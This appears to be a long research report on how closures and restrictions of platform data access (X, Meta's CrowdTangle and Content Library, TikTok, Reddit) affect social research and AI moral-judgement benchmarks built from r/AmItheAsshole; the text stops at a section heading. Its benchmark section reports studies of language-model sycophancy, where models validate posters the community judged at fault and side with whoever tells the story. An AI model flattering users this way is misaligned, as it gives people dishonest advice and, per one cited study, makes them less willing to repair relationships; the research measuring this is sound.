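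Megan Brown presented further results at an International Communication Association conference in June 2024. *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (Bruns, 2024), a set of notes on the talk, records responses from 168 research groups and reports that about 60% of all projects had stalled, ended or moved to another platform. Many groups had been building software, dashboards or public datasets that they could no longer maintain. Brown was probably presenting a fuller analysis of the original survey, which had 167 responses, so the talk does not independently confirm the first results.

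The survey is good evidence that the closure disrupted at least 100 projects, because the respondents were describing their own work. It cannot show what share of all Twitter research was disrupted, because the respondents were volunteers and the coalition was looking for people affected by the changes. The total also combines different kinds of loss, since a team that moved to another platform may still have answered its research question.

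Reddit was by far the most popular alternative, followed by TikTok and YouTube. Researchers who moved to Reddit's API in 2023 now face a second closure in March 2027.

### What the publication counts show

Murtfeldt and colleagues tried to measure the effect across all disciplines by searching eight databases for studies that used Twitter data. They checked a sample of at least 50 results from each database by hand to estimate how many were relevant. In the first version of their paper, from April 2024, they counted 27,453 studies and reported 13% fewer in 2023 than in 2022.

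That fall appeared largely because the count stopped on 12 December 2023, and databases can take months to list new papers. The latest version of *RIP Twitter API*, which extends the search through 2024, finds 33,306 studies and a 0.6% rise in 2023. The 13% fall now appears in 2024. Before the closure, the number of studies had grown by a median of 25% a year.

If that growth had continued, there would have been about 1.56 times as many studies in 2024 as in 2022. There were actually about 0.88 times as many, which is 44% below the trend. This calculation probably exaggerates the loss, because the median includes Twitter's early years, when there were few papers and their number could grow quickly.

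Publication lag makes the timing hard to interpret. Murtfeldt and colleagues assume that much of the data for papers published in 2023 was collected before the closure. If so, the new prices can explain little of that year's sudden halt in growth, and their full effect would appear only after 2024.

The end of the pandemic may explain part of the halt. *A systematic review of social science studies analyzing social media data, 2010-2024*, which covers 59 journals, found that the use of Twitter data surged between 2020 and 2022, a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic and a US presidential election. Research using social media data declined between 2022 and 2024, mainly because fewer papers used Twitter and Facebook.

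Interest in Twitter had begun to fall in some fields before the API closed. Smith and colleagues examined 1,409 papers on cities that used social media data and found that the use of Twitter dropped markedly from 2022. They could not determine the cause, but suggested that declining interest in the platform might have contributed alongside reduced access. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026) reports that the share of papers at the International Conference on Web and Social Media mentioning Twitter in the title or abstract peaked at 45.7% in 2012–2016. In 2026 it was 15.6%, just below Reddit's 16.1%.

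People were also leaving X, which makes it less useful for studying the wider public, regardless of what the data cost. Smith and colleagues cite a report from December 2024 that the number of active US users had fallen by 8.4% since October. PsyPost described a study that found academics had also become less active after Musk's takeover, though it could not prove that he had caused the drop. The study relied on the free API, so the researchers could not easily continue it to see whether the academics came back.

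Some decline in Twitter research may be welcome, because the platform was overrepresented. In the review of 59 journals, Twitter supplied data for 51% of the papers that used social media data, although only about 21% of Americans used it. YouTube appeared in 17% of the papers, although about 84% of Americans used it. Bruns thought the shift to other platforms "not entirely unwelcome" for this reason, but noted that researchers were still choosing platforms by where they could get data.

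The new prices are a more plausible explanation for the fall in 2024 than for the halt in 2023, because more of the projects that lost access would have been due to publish by 2024. But none of the counts can separate the effect of the prices from the effect of users leaving X. A better test would compare groups that could afford the new prices with similar groups that could not.

### The suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

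In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation that had reported a rise in hate speech on the platform after Musk bought it. X accused the centre's researchers of breaking its terms of service by improperly collecting public tweets. According to SHOOTonline, X said the reports had cost it millions of dollars in lost advertising. The suit also relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking.

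Judge Charles Breyer of the federal court in San Francisco appeared sceptical at a hearing in early 2024. He asked how the centre could have broken any rule by reporting on posts that anyone could read. He dismissed the suit that March, and X appealed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and several other organisations asked the appeal court to uphold the dismissal. In a post for the foundation, Nayar argued that X was using the suit to punish the centre for criticising the company.

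By the start of October 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western United States, had heard the case. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the centre and a second non-profit could be liable for publishing true information. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If it rejects only the damages claim, researchers would have less reason to fear having to pay for lost advertising, but they still would not know whether X's terms can lawfully forbid them to scrape public posts.

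The suit seems to have discouraged other researchers long before any final ruling. About half of the coalition's respondents said they worried about legal action if they continued to study X. In notes on the 2024 talk, Bruns reports that over half had cancelled projects because they feared a suit. The first figure is more reliable because it comes from an interview with one of the survey's researchers. Bruns was summarizing a talk and may have confused worrying about a suit with cancelling a project because of it.

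Lukito connected this fear with the loss of the API. Some researchers had considered scraping X instead, but Musk's readiness to sue scrapers and critics put them off. The survey cannot separate the effect of this fear from that of the prices, because X introduced the prices and filed the suit within months of each other. Winning in court may not remove the fear, since the centre has spent more than three years defending its use of public posts.

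## Meta and TikTok: open tools replaced by supervised ones

Meta and TikTok still give researchers data, but they choose who receives it and restrict its use. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and academics had used fairly freely, and offered researchers the Meta Content Library instead. TikTok introduced its Research API in 2023 with strict controls.

### What CrowdTangle did

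CrowdTangle showed how many likes, comments and shares public posts on Facebook and Instagram received. Users could search by keyword, follow lists of accounts, track those accounts' growth and download the results. Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur founded it in 2011, and Facebook bought it in 2016 and made it free. According to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool*, tens of thousands of people had access.

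Misinformation researchers writing for the University of Technology Sydney (2024) had used CrowdTangle to study far-right accounts during the pandemic and to check whether Meta's moderation reduced vaccine misinformation. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino worked on a project that used it to detect accounts sharing links in a coordinated way. The project sent its results to fact-checkers three times a day, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle*. Another researcher told the magazine that people with no programming skills could use the tool.

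CrowdTangle was less useful for studying norms because it covered mainly pages and groups with more than 25,000 followers, as Mimizuka and colleagues note, and did not include the text of comments. A researcher could see that a post had 4,000 comments but not whether the commenters agreed with the author or rebuked them.

### Why Meta closed it

Meta announced in March 2024 that CrowdTangle would close on 14 August. Ortutay (2024) reported in *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* that dozens of organisations had asked the company to keep it running until January, after the US elections. Meta kept to its date. According to Social Media Today, the company said it wanted to concentrate on its new research tools, designed to meet new regulations and its own privacy standards. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called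 CrowdTangle a "degrading tool" because it could not measure how many people had seen a post.

Clegg was right that engagement is a poor measure of reach. A post that provokes a long argument may reach fewer people than one that most readers scroll past. The Content Library includes view counts, which CrowdTangle lacked. That was a reason to improve CrowdTangle or to run both tools for a while, but it does not explain why Meta had to close CrowdTangle before an election.

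Privacy is not a convincing explanation either. Meta lets approved library users download posts from Facebook pages with at least 15,000 followers, and from profiles that are verified or have at least 25,000 followers. These are broadly the accounts that CrowdTangle covered. Meta evidently accepts that researchers can hold copies of these posts, but commercial newsrooms lost access to them.

Reputation probably mattered more. In 2020 the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose set up a Twitter bot that used CrowdTangle to list the link posts with the most engagement on Facebook each day. Right-wing commentators regularly dominated the list, which embarrassed Facebook's executives. Clegg later said that CrowdTangle had been built for another purpose, but Alice Marwick, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, told Engadget that Facebook staff had trained academics to use it.

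Demand for AI training data is unlikely to be the main reason Meta closed CrowdTangle, because Meta began winding the tool down before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and before Reddit started selling licences. Meta broke up CrowdTangle's team in 2021 and stopped accepting new users in 2022, according to Engadget's *Meta sets a date for killing off CrowdTangle*. Mimizuka and colleagues count AI among the general causes of closures since 2023, and it may have given Meta another reason to prevent bulk downloads from the new library. But the evidence for this is much weaker than for Reddit, whose chief executive said openly that AI companies should pay.

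### Who can use the Meta Content Library

Clegg announced the library's general release in *New Tools to Support Independent Research* (2023). The library now covers comments and public posts on Facebook and Instagram, including posts from personal accounts with as few as 100 followers, as well as Threads and WhatsApp Channels. Privacy is a better argument for controls on the library than it was for closing CrowdTangle, because someone with 100 followers has not sought publicity as a news outlet has.

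Applicants to the Meta Content Library must belong to a university or a non-profit organisation that does research. This excludes most journalists unless they work for a non-profit newsroom or with a research institution. When CrowdTangle closed, the library reportedly had only several hundred users.

In the application, the lead researcher explains the project's scientific or public value, the data it needs and whether it concerns systemic risks in the EU. CASD, a French centre for secure data access, checks the application, usually in two to three weeks. Meta may then take another two to three weeks to process it. Access lasts two years.

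This process may be easier than the one in 2024, when API applicants needed approval from an ethics board, signatures from their institution and proof of technical skills. In the survey by Mimizuka and colleagues, twelve respondents said they had not applied to the library because they found the process problematic, and five said the same about CrowdTangle.

Meta does not ask to read papers before publication. But its terms allow it to end access "at any time and for any or no reason", so the contract does little to protect a researcher whose findings embarrass the company.

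### Working inside a clean room

Approved researchers can search and read posts on the library's website. To analyse them with their own programs, they have to use the API inside a clean room, a remote computing environment that keeps the data from leaving. Meta's *Secure computing platforms* compares the two they can choose between, Meta's own Secure Research Environment and the SOMAR enclave. ICPSR, a social science data archive at the University of Michigan, runs SOMAR.

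| | Meta's environment | SOMAR enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Free | $371 a month, plus $1,000 for a new project |
| Language models | Open models that Meta has approved | Open models, some after a security review |
| What researchers can export | Code, graphs and images | Code, graphs, tables and summary statistics, after review |
| Deleted posts | Meta clears researchers' files every month | Researchers remove deleted posts every 180 days |

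The deletion rules do not apply to approved projects on systemic risks in the EU. No one can export the posts themselves from either clean room.

Both also cut researchers off from outside software. According to Meta's *WorkSpaces Secure Browser*, researchers using its environment cannot open other websites, copy text out of their notebooks or upload their own datasets. A team that has surveyed the members of a Facebook group therefore could not match the answers to the group's posts there. ICPSR's *SOMAR Virtual Data Enclave (VDE)* lists similar restrictions on internet access and copying. ICPSR staff usually take 5 to 10 business days to review files a team wants to bring in.

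Researchers can run language models on the data, but only models that fit inside the supervised environment. Meta considers only text-based models with an open-source licence, according to its *Download machine learning models*. Its hardware page lists a graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. A model with eight billion parameters needs about that much at the usual precision, so anything larger would have to be compressed. None of the models that ICPSR names has more than about four billion parameters. Such models can sort posts by topic, but researchers cannot send a post to the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

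Each researcher can retrieve up to 500,000 records a week. This is enough for many studies of posts, but comments use it up quickly. One Instagram post in a recent audit had about 3.2 million comments, which would take more than six weeks to collect.

### TikTok's Research API

TikTok first offered its Research API to academics in the US and extended it to Europe in July 2023 (Times Higher Education, *Restrictions on social media data harming research, says paper*, 2023). Applicants must work for a non-profit institution and have their project approved by its ethics committee and by TikTok. TikTok's *Frequently Asked Questions* limits use to 1,000 requests a day, each returning up to 100 videos or comments. A team of up to ten people shares this limit.

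TikTok's API leaves out videos by people under 18 and by creators in Canada. New videos can take 48 hours to appear, and view counts can be ten days old. Non-academic researchers have to work in TikTok's own computing environment, where its employees check the results of larger queries by hand before releasing them.

Researchers who keep TikTok data must request it again every 30 days (originally every 15) and delete whatever the API no longer returns. Refreshing a collection of one million videos uses ten days' allowance, leaving about two-thirds of the month for new data. The rule protects people who take down their own videos, but it also makes researchers delete videos that TikTok removed for violating its policies, which are often the ones a misinformation researcher most needs.

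AI companies' demand for data explains even less of TikTok's policy, because TikTok was opening access in 2023 while Reddit and X were restricting it. EU law is a more likely reason for both the opening and its timing. TikTok does have its own use for users' posts, since its US terms, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *TikTok Terms of Service*, let it train AI models on them.

### How complete the data are

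Some low retrieval rates are weak evidence of the API's quality. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) received at most 65% of the 72,000 videos it requested. But TikTok counts deleted and private videos towards the number requested without returning them, so much of the shortfall may have been videos that were no longer public.

In *TikTok's Research API*, Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by checking the missing videos on TikTok itself. The API initially returned nothing for 70,239 of about 260,000 videos from donated viewing histories. About 36% of these were no longer public, and repeated requests recovered another 18%. The remaining 46%, about one in eight of all the videos in the donated histories, were still public but unavailable through the API.

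Nearly 10,000 of the missing public videos were advertisements, and many others came from Canada. That left roughly 15,000, about 6% of the original collection, with no clear explanation. A few were TikTok's own announcements, including one by its chief executive that had more than 30 million views.

Part of the problem was that when a batch of 100 requests included videos that were no longer public, the API sometimes withheld public ones as well. Requesting each video separately helped, but under the quota, two checks of each of the 32,000 videos still missing at that point would have taken 64 days. Researchers who search by hashtag have no list to compare with the results, so they may never notice such gaps. They could also end up deleting public videos from their collections, because TikTok's refresh rule applies to anything the API stops returning.

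In a second test, Entrena-Serrano and colleagues took ten videos from each of 339 creators whose work TikTok's German feed had recommended to logged-out visitors during one week. The API returned all ten videos for 69.3% of the creators and none for 1.5%, including the British newspaper The Sun. The gaps were therefore not limited to videos from the donated viewing histories.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, examined both companies' research tools. They ran an automated account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and another on TikTok around the 2025 German election, and recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts. They concluded that researchers could get about 50% of the Instagram posts and 75% of the TikTok posts through these tools.

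The Instagram figure is out of date. It matches the share of posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which was Meta's minimum for full access. Meta has since lowered the minimum to 100, which would exclude only 2.5% of the same posts, though some could be missing for other reasons. On TikTok, most of the loss seems to have come from videos leaving the platform, since 23% were unavailable by early March 2025. Only 54% of the political videos were still online then, compared with 79% of the others. A researcher who started collecting after the election would therefore have had a misleading sample of what voters saw.

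Bekavac and Mayer also report that researchers receive 42% of the data fields that Instagram sends to a user's browser, and 17% of TikTok's. The Instagram figure comes from a single post, and the TikTok figure from a comparison made in 2023. Some missing fields may have no research value, but others appear to record fact-checks, content warnings and limits on sharing. Without these, researchers cannot easily tell whether a false post that spread carried a warning.

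Evidence about the Facebook part of the library is mostly anecdotal. Brandi Geurkink of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research told Engadget that some searches returned fewer than 50 results in the library when they had returned hundreds in CrowdTangle. The European Commission has preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach of their duties to researchers.

### Why a misinformation study can work and an AI test cannot

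Suppose a team wants to know how a false claim about a vaccine spread on Facebook. It searches the Meta Content Library for the claim and finds 200,000 posts, well within the weekly allowance. In the clean room, the team uses a small language model to separate posts that repeat the claim from posts that correct it. It then plots the weekly views of each kind and exports the graph. The team can publish its findings without releasing any posts, and another approved team can repeat the search, although some posts will no longer be available.

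Now suppose the team wants to test whether AI models can recognise when a comment breaks a Facebook group's norms. It selects 2,000 comments and records how other members responded to each. The library is better than CrowdTangle for this step because it includes comments. But the team cannot send the comments to a commercial model from inside the clean room, or export them to run the test elsewhere. It could test a small open model and publish the score, but other laboratories could not run the same test on their own models.

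Meta's terms also forbid using the data "for benchmarking purposes". Meta may have meant commercial comparisons, since the ban appears beside one on developing competing products. But read literally, the ban also covers AI benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare models.

A university team using TikTok's API would have more freedom to analyse comments on its own computers, but TikTok's terms bar it from sharing the data, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The test would also shrink at every refresh. A test built on 1,000 videos would have about 770 left within two months if they disappeared as quickly as those in Bekavac and Mayer's sample. A later model could then score differently just because those videos were missing.

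## Tests of moral judgement built from r/AmItheAsshole

Researchers have tested language models on disputes from r/AmItheAsshole since 2020. According to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), the subreddit grew from 234 posts in 2014 to 134,915 in 2020, while the average number of comments per post rose from about 11 to 80. Even so, posts that were not in the models' training data are increasingly hard to find.

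### From a quarrel to a labelled item

In one post, a salesperson came to the door, and the poster said "Sorry, not interested" and shut it before the salesperson could speak. A friend called this rude, but the poster thought it had saved both poster and salesperson time, and asked the subreddit "AITA?" ("Am I the asshole?"). All seven commenters who voted put the salesperson in the wrong.

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) uses this post to show how a quarrel becomes a test item. Commenters choose one of four verdicts, or INFO if they need to know more, by typing an abbreviation that a program can find and count. The story serves as the question and the votes as the answer. In the table below, the individual votes come from a sample in *Scruples*, and the top comments come from *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen,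 2025).

| Vote | Who is at fault | Share of individual votes, 2018–19 | Share of top comments, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA ("Not the Asshole") | The other person | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| YTA ("You're the Asshole") | The author | 29.8% | 17% |
| NAH ("No Assholes Here") | No one | 8.9% | About 2% |
| ESH ("Everyone Sucks Here") | Everyone | 4.8% | About 2% |
| INFO | Undecided | 2.1% | About 2% |

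The subreddit treats the verdict of the highest-scoring comment as official, which hides disagreement. If 60 commenters side with the author and 40 don't, the official verdict will probably be NTA, just as it would be if all 100 agreed. A model that answers YTA gets no credit, although 40 people gave the same answer. The rule may also explain why NTA is so much more common in the last column, though the two samples come from different years.

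The voters are volunteers who have heard only one side of the story. Reddit's verdicts reflect Western and especially American norms, as Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge about their own test in *ELEPHANT*. *Controversy and Group Certainty* cites a 2022 study which found that male and older posters were more likely to be judged negatively. The voters may be prejudiced, or those posters may have described worse behaviour.

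In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is, and that researchers should ask whose values a test records. Tests built from r/AmItheAsshole record the values of people who chose to judge strangers' disputes, at the time they voted.

### Scruples and ETHICS

Lourie and colleagues built the first large dataset from the subreddit. They took posts dated November 2018 to April 2019 from Pushshift and extracted 32,766 stories with 626,714 votes. Half of the stories had eight votes or fewer.

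The team also had to keep the posts from revealing the verdicts, because people often edit a post after reading the comments and may concede the argument. A bot on the subreddit copies each post's original wording into the comments, so the team used those copies and discarded any post without one.

Because voters disagree, even a perfect model could not predict every label. Lourie and colleagues estimated the score of an ideal predictor given the share of the community that would choose each verdict, but not which members would vote. It would score about 0.71 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that here weights the five verdicts equally. Human participants scored 0.49, and RoBERTa, a strong language model at the time, scored 0.31.

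The models did much better when they judged short descriptions of actions instead of stories. A version of RoBERTa was almost as good as humans (0.78 against 0.80) at picking which of two actions people thought worse, such as putting parsley on a roommate's eggs or telling a family to quieten their toddler in a library. Lourie and colleagues concluded that the models' main difficulty might be following complicated stories, since they had learned many simple moral judgements.

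The ETHICS benchmark, from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has more than 130,000 examples, including about 11,000 longer scenarios selected from Reddit. For the Reddit scenarios, a model has to say whether the narrator clearly should not have acted as described. To exclude ambiguous cases, the team asked paid workers to relabel examples and dropped those on which the workers disagreed. This makes the answers more dependable but removes the difficult cases in which people are most likely to want advice.

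Both teams published their data in 2020, so developers could have trained any current model on every item. The two benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest.

### What recent tests have found

Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven models 10,826 posts written between October 2022 and March 2023. GPT-4 came closest to the official verdicts, but its agreement was only 0.34 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Simple accuracy would have been misleading, because a program that always answered NTA ("not the asshole") would have matched 76.4% of the verdicts. The models also disagreed with one another. Llama 2 blamed the poster in 79.2% of the posts, while Claude Haiku did so in 8.3%.

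A real dispute can test things that a short invented one might not. In one post, an 18-year-old with social anxiety asked her sister to go into a shop and buy her emergency contraception, and the sister told her to do it herself. The top commenter blamed the sister because of what could happen if the young woman went without the pill. Claude Haiku's verdict favoured the sister, on the grounds that facing fears builds confidence, and GPT-4's verdict was that no one was to blame. Most of the models' responses focused on shyness and gave little weight to what she was buying.

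Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, recorded how commenters were split on each dilemma instead of reducing their judgements to one verdict. They asked each model about each dilemma many times and compared its share of "acceptable" answers with the share among commenters. The best GPT models differed from the commenters by 25 percentage points on average, and by about 34 points on the most disputed dilemmas. A model that does well on clear cases may therefore be a poor guide to cases that divide people.

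Cheng and colleagues used the subreddit to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models were 46 percentage points more likely than human commenters to validate the poster's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept the poster's framing.

That result might only mean that the models' norms differ from Reddit's. To rule this out, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which the community had judged the poster not at fault and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other person's point of view. A model that answers NTA to both versions is siding with whoever tells the story. On average, the models did this for 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

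The average is probably too high. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week course project, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out the worst thing the poster did, "not the asshole" (NTA) may be the right verdict. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 points, but much of the effect remained.

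In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants. They found that a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility after a quarrel and repair the relationship.

The wording of a test can matter as much as the choice of model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 posts from early 2025 and varied the presentation. Small edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about as often as the models changed their answers when asked the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. On a smaller sample, moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5%.

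When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models the story with no instructions, the share of answers that blamed only its author fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. People who ask a chatbot for advice rarely give it a list of verdicts, so tests that provide one may make models look more critical than they are in ordinary use.

### How researchers look for contamination

A model's training data may include a post without its comments, or the post with its verdict. Only the second includes the answer, but most detection methods measure the model's familiarity with the text, which doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

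The most direct way to check whether a model has already seen the test items is to search its training data for them. A program looks for long runs of identical words, since two people are unlikely to write the same 13 words in a row by chance. The search requires access to the training data, which the developers of most leading models do not publish. It also misses posts that have been retold in other words, as popular posts from r/AmItheAsshole often are.

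A completion test checks whether a model was trained on a particular post, and it requires only the finished model. The researcher supplies the first half of the post and asks the model to continue. If the model reproduces the next two sentences, including an odd detail that nobody could guess, it was almost certainly trained on them. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model was not trained on the post, because a model can retain the gist of a thread without its wording, and developers also train models not to recite text.

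Membership inference uses the probabilities that a model assigns to words. These tend to be higher for text from the model's training data than for similar text outside it, so an unusually predictable post may have been in the data. But many posts on the subreddit are predictable because they follow the same pattern, with ages in brackets and a closing question. To set a threshold for what counts as unusual, the researcher needs comparable posts that were certainly not in the training data, which usually means recent ones. Even then, the method may only be detecting differences between older and newer posts. Companies also often withhold the probabilities.

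Most recent studies tried to avoid contamination by choosing posts by date. Sachdeva and van Nuenen picked what they believed were the latest posts outside the models' training data, but some developers had not disclosed what their data covered. Their later study used posts from early 2025 to reduce overlap with known training data. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024, after the cut-off of the GPT models they tested. They also tested models from five other families, whose cut-offs may differ.

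As a further precaution, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every post without the subreddit's jargon and asked it three times whether the result seemed to come from r/AmItheAsshole. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never identified. The model's identification of the rest is weak evidence that it had memorised them, because it may have recognised only the kind of story people post there. A useful check would be to show it newly written quarrels never posted on Reddit and count how often it made the same guess.

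Rewriting posts to prevent contamination may also change the judgement that the test is supposed to measure. In the 2026 study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, removing the subreddit's language while keeping the first person changed 21.3% of the verdicts. Some verdicts might have changed because the models no longer recognised a familiar post, and others because the new wording made the author sound different.

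*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the ELEPHANT study, used posts from existing collections, one of which dated from 2020. The models could easily have been trained on those posts. If they had memorised that the community blamed a post's author, they should have been more critical of that author, so contamination would have hidden some of their sycophancy.

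### Comparing scores before and after the cut-off

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on posts from before and after its training cut-off. Suppose a model's training data end in June 2026. A team tests it on 1,000 posts from the six months before the cut-off and 1,000 from the six months after. It agrees with the official verdict on 78% of the earlier posts and 72% of the later ones. (These figures are invented.)

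The standard error of the six-point difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{1000} + \frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{1000}} \approx 0.019$$

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2 to 9.8 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Memorised verdicts could explain it, but so could changes in the posts or the voters.

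The community's norms may have changed. Suppose that every verdict is either NTA or YTA, and that voters would now decide 11% of cases differently. If those cases are typical, the model now gets wrong the 78% of them that it used to get right, and gets right the other 22%. Its score falls by about six points (56% of 11), even if it had memorised nothing. It would be surprising if 11% of verdicts changed within a year. But a comparison may span several years, and the people who vote on the subreddit can change faster than its members' opinions.

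AI-written posts could have the same effect. If AI tools wrote a fifth of the later posts, and the model's verdicts matched the voters' on only 48% of those, its overall score would fall from 78% to 72%. AI-written comments could instead make the later verdicts more like a model's answers, which would raise its score on the new posts and hide real contamination.

The mix of cases can also change the score. A program that always answers NTA ("not the asshole") has memorised nothing, but its score falls by six points if the share of NTA verdicts does. The team should therefore match the two samples on the share of each verdict and on how closely the voters agreed. It also has to keep the prompt identical, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed many verdicts just by moving the instructions.

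A better check is to give both sets of posts to an older model whose training ended before either set was written. Suppose its score falls from 74% to 70%. It cannot have memorised any of the posts, so the posts or their verdicts must have changed in some way. That change would account for about four points of the newer model's six-point drop. The remaining two points would be too few to distinguish from chance with samples of this size.

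This check works only while the older model remains available, which is easier to ensure with a downloadable model than with one that a company can withdraw. The recent studies of r/AmItheAsshole used carefully chosen dates but did not report such a comparison, so they do not show how much contamination affects scores on these tests.

### What Reddit's closure changes

This research continued after Reddit's 2023 restrictions. Russo and colleagues obtained posts from late 2024. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the API to collect posts from early 2025. For *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), they got the identifiers of recent posts from Academic Torrents, a site for sharing large research files, and then requested the posts themselves from the API.

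That second step will no longer be possible after March 2027 without an agreement with Reddit. The closure will also affect work on old posts, because many datasets contain only identifiers or lack the comments. Sachdeva and van Nuenen trained their classifiers on another team's catalogue of more than 300,000 posts, but had to get the text through Reddit's API. Cheng and colleagues used the API to fetch the top comments for posts that others had collected. After the closure, researchers in the same position will have to find the missing text in an archive.

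No one has yet tried to run these tests after the closure, so the other consequences are inferred from Reddit's plans and contracts. Outsiders will probably lose their supply of new disputes, while Google and OpenAI continue to receive posts under licence. Either company could test an unreleased model on last week's disputes and then add them to its training data, and an independent laboratory could not repeat the test. Neither company has said whether it uses the posts this way.

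Licences could also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose an outside team collects 1,000 posts and tests models on them for two years. A developer with a licence may have trained its latest model on all of them, and a developer without one on none. The licensed company's model could then score higher even if the two models were equally good at judging unfamiliar disputes.

Even a post made the same day may not fairly test a model that can search the web, because the model may find the thread and read the votes. Researchers can turn search off when they test a model through its developer's API, but they then learn less about the chatbots people use, which may search before giving advice. Requiring a login to read Reddit might block some of these searches, but a company with a licence for Reddit's data may not need to search the public pages.

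Reddit bans redistribution of its data, and sharing test items also raises privacy concerns because a detailed story can identify its author. In their 2026 study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva restrict the compiled dataset to authorised researchers but plan to publish the dilemmas with the models' verdicts. Publishing the items helps others find errors, as Wang did in ELEPHANT's rewritten posts.

### Could closed data make a better test?

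Closure could arguably improve these tests. If Reddit kept crawlers out and a neutral organisation held the posts and verdicts, a test might stay out of training data for much longer.

The organisation would have to withhold the posts from every developer, which Reddit does not do now. Reddit is not neutral, because it sells posts to two of the companies whose models researchers most want to test. No one can make a post secret once thousands of people have read it. At most, a neutral body could receive new posts each week, wait for the votes and test the available models straight away. This would work well only because the posts were new, so an open API would work equally well.

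A test stays private more reliably if its disputes have never been online. An organisation could ask people to write down real quarrels, pay a panel to judge them and publish only the scores. It could choose a panel that represents a country's population, which r/AmItheAsshole does not. To test a commercial model, the organisation would need either a copy to run on its own computers or a contract forbidding the company that runs the model from keeping the items. It would also have to let outside auditors see the items, or nobody could find faults like those in ELEPHANT.

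Some researchers already write new items instead of using posts directly, though not always to avoid contamination. GPT-4 wrote the dilemmas in *DailyDilemmas* (2024) by expanding short descriptions of actions that another team had gathered from several subreddits. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) adapted disputes from r/AmItheAsshole and similar communities and recruited paid participants from several countries. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used only synthetic scenarios, so it needed no personal disclosures.

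Generating new dilemmas reduces the need for Reddit data, but the results may be less realistic than real posts. *DailyDilemmas* still used posts from r/AmItheAsshole, obtained through Reddit's official access programme, to check its generated dilemmas. Lourie and colleagues had avoided paying people to write stories because such writers often leave patterns that models can exploit. A dilemma written by GPT-4 may have a similar weakness, since it contains the details that a model treats as relevant. By contrast, the sister's request for emergency contraception was hard to judge because the important fact was easy to overlook.

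The cost is manageable for a small test. A set of 1,000 new disputes with eight votes each, the median number in *Scruples*, would need 8,000 paid judgements. The set would cover a narrower range of quarrels than the subreddit, and the panel would have to judge new disputes whenever the old ones leaked. But it would probably be more reliable than reusing old Reddit posts for comparing a few leading models once or twice a year.

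Another option is to stop scoring verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements of carefully selected scenarios, which may reveal little about their moral reasoning. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes an alternative, MoReBench, which has 1,000 scenarios and about 23,000 criteria written by experts. A memorised "YTA" would be little help because a model has to identify the considerations that matter. But the criteria could leak too, and they record what experts think a good answer should contain, so researchers studying how ordinary people judge one another would still need ordinary people's verdicts.

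## Studies of community rules and removed comments

Members of r/AmItheAsshole state their verdicts openly, but most communities rarely state their norms until someone breaks them. A reader of r/askscience sees careful answers and few personal stories, but can't tell whether nobody posts such stories there or moderators remove them. Researchers can learn what moderators tolerate from the comments that stay up, but they also need the removed comments to learn what moderators don't allow.

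### How researchers recovered removed comments

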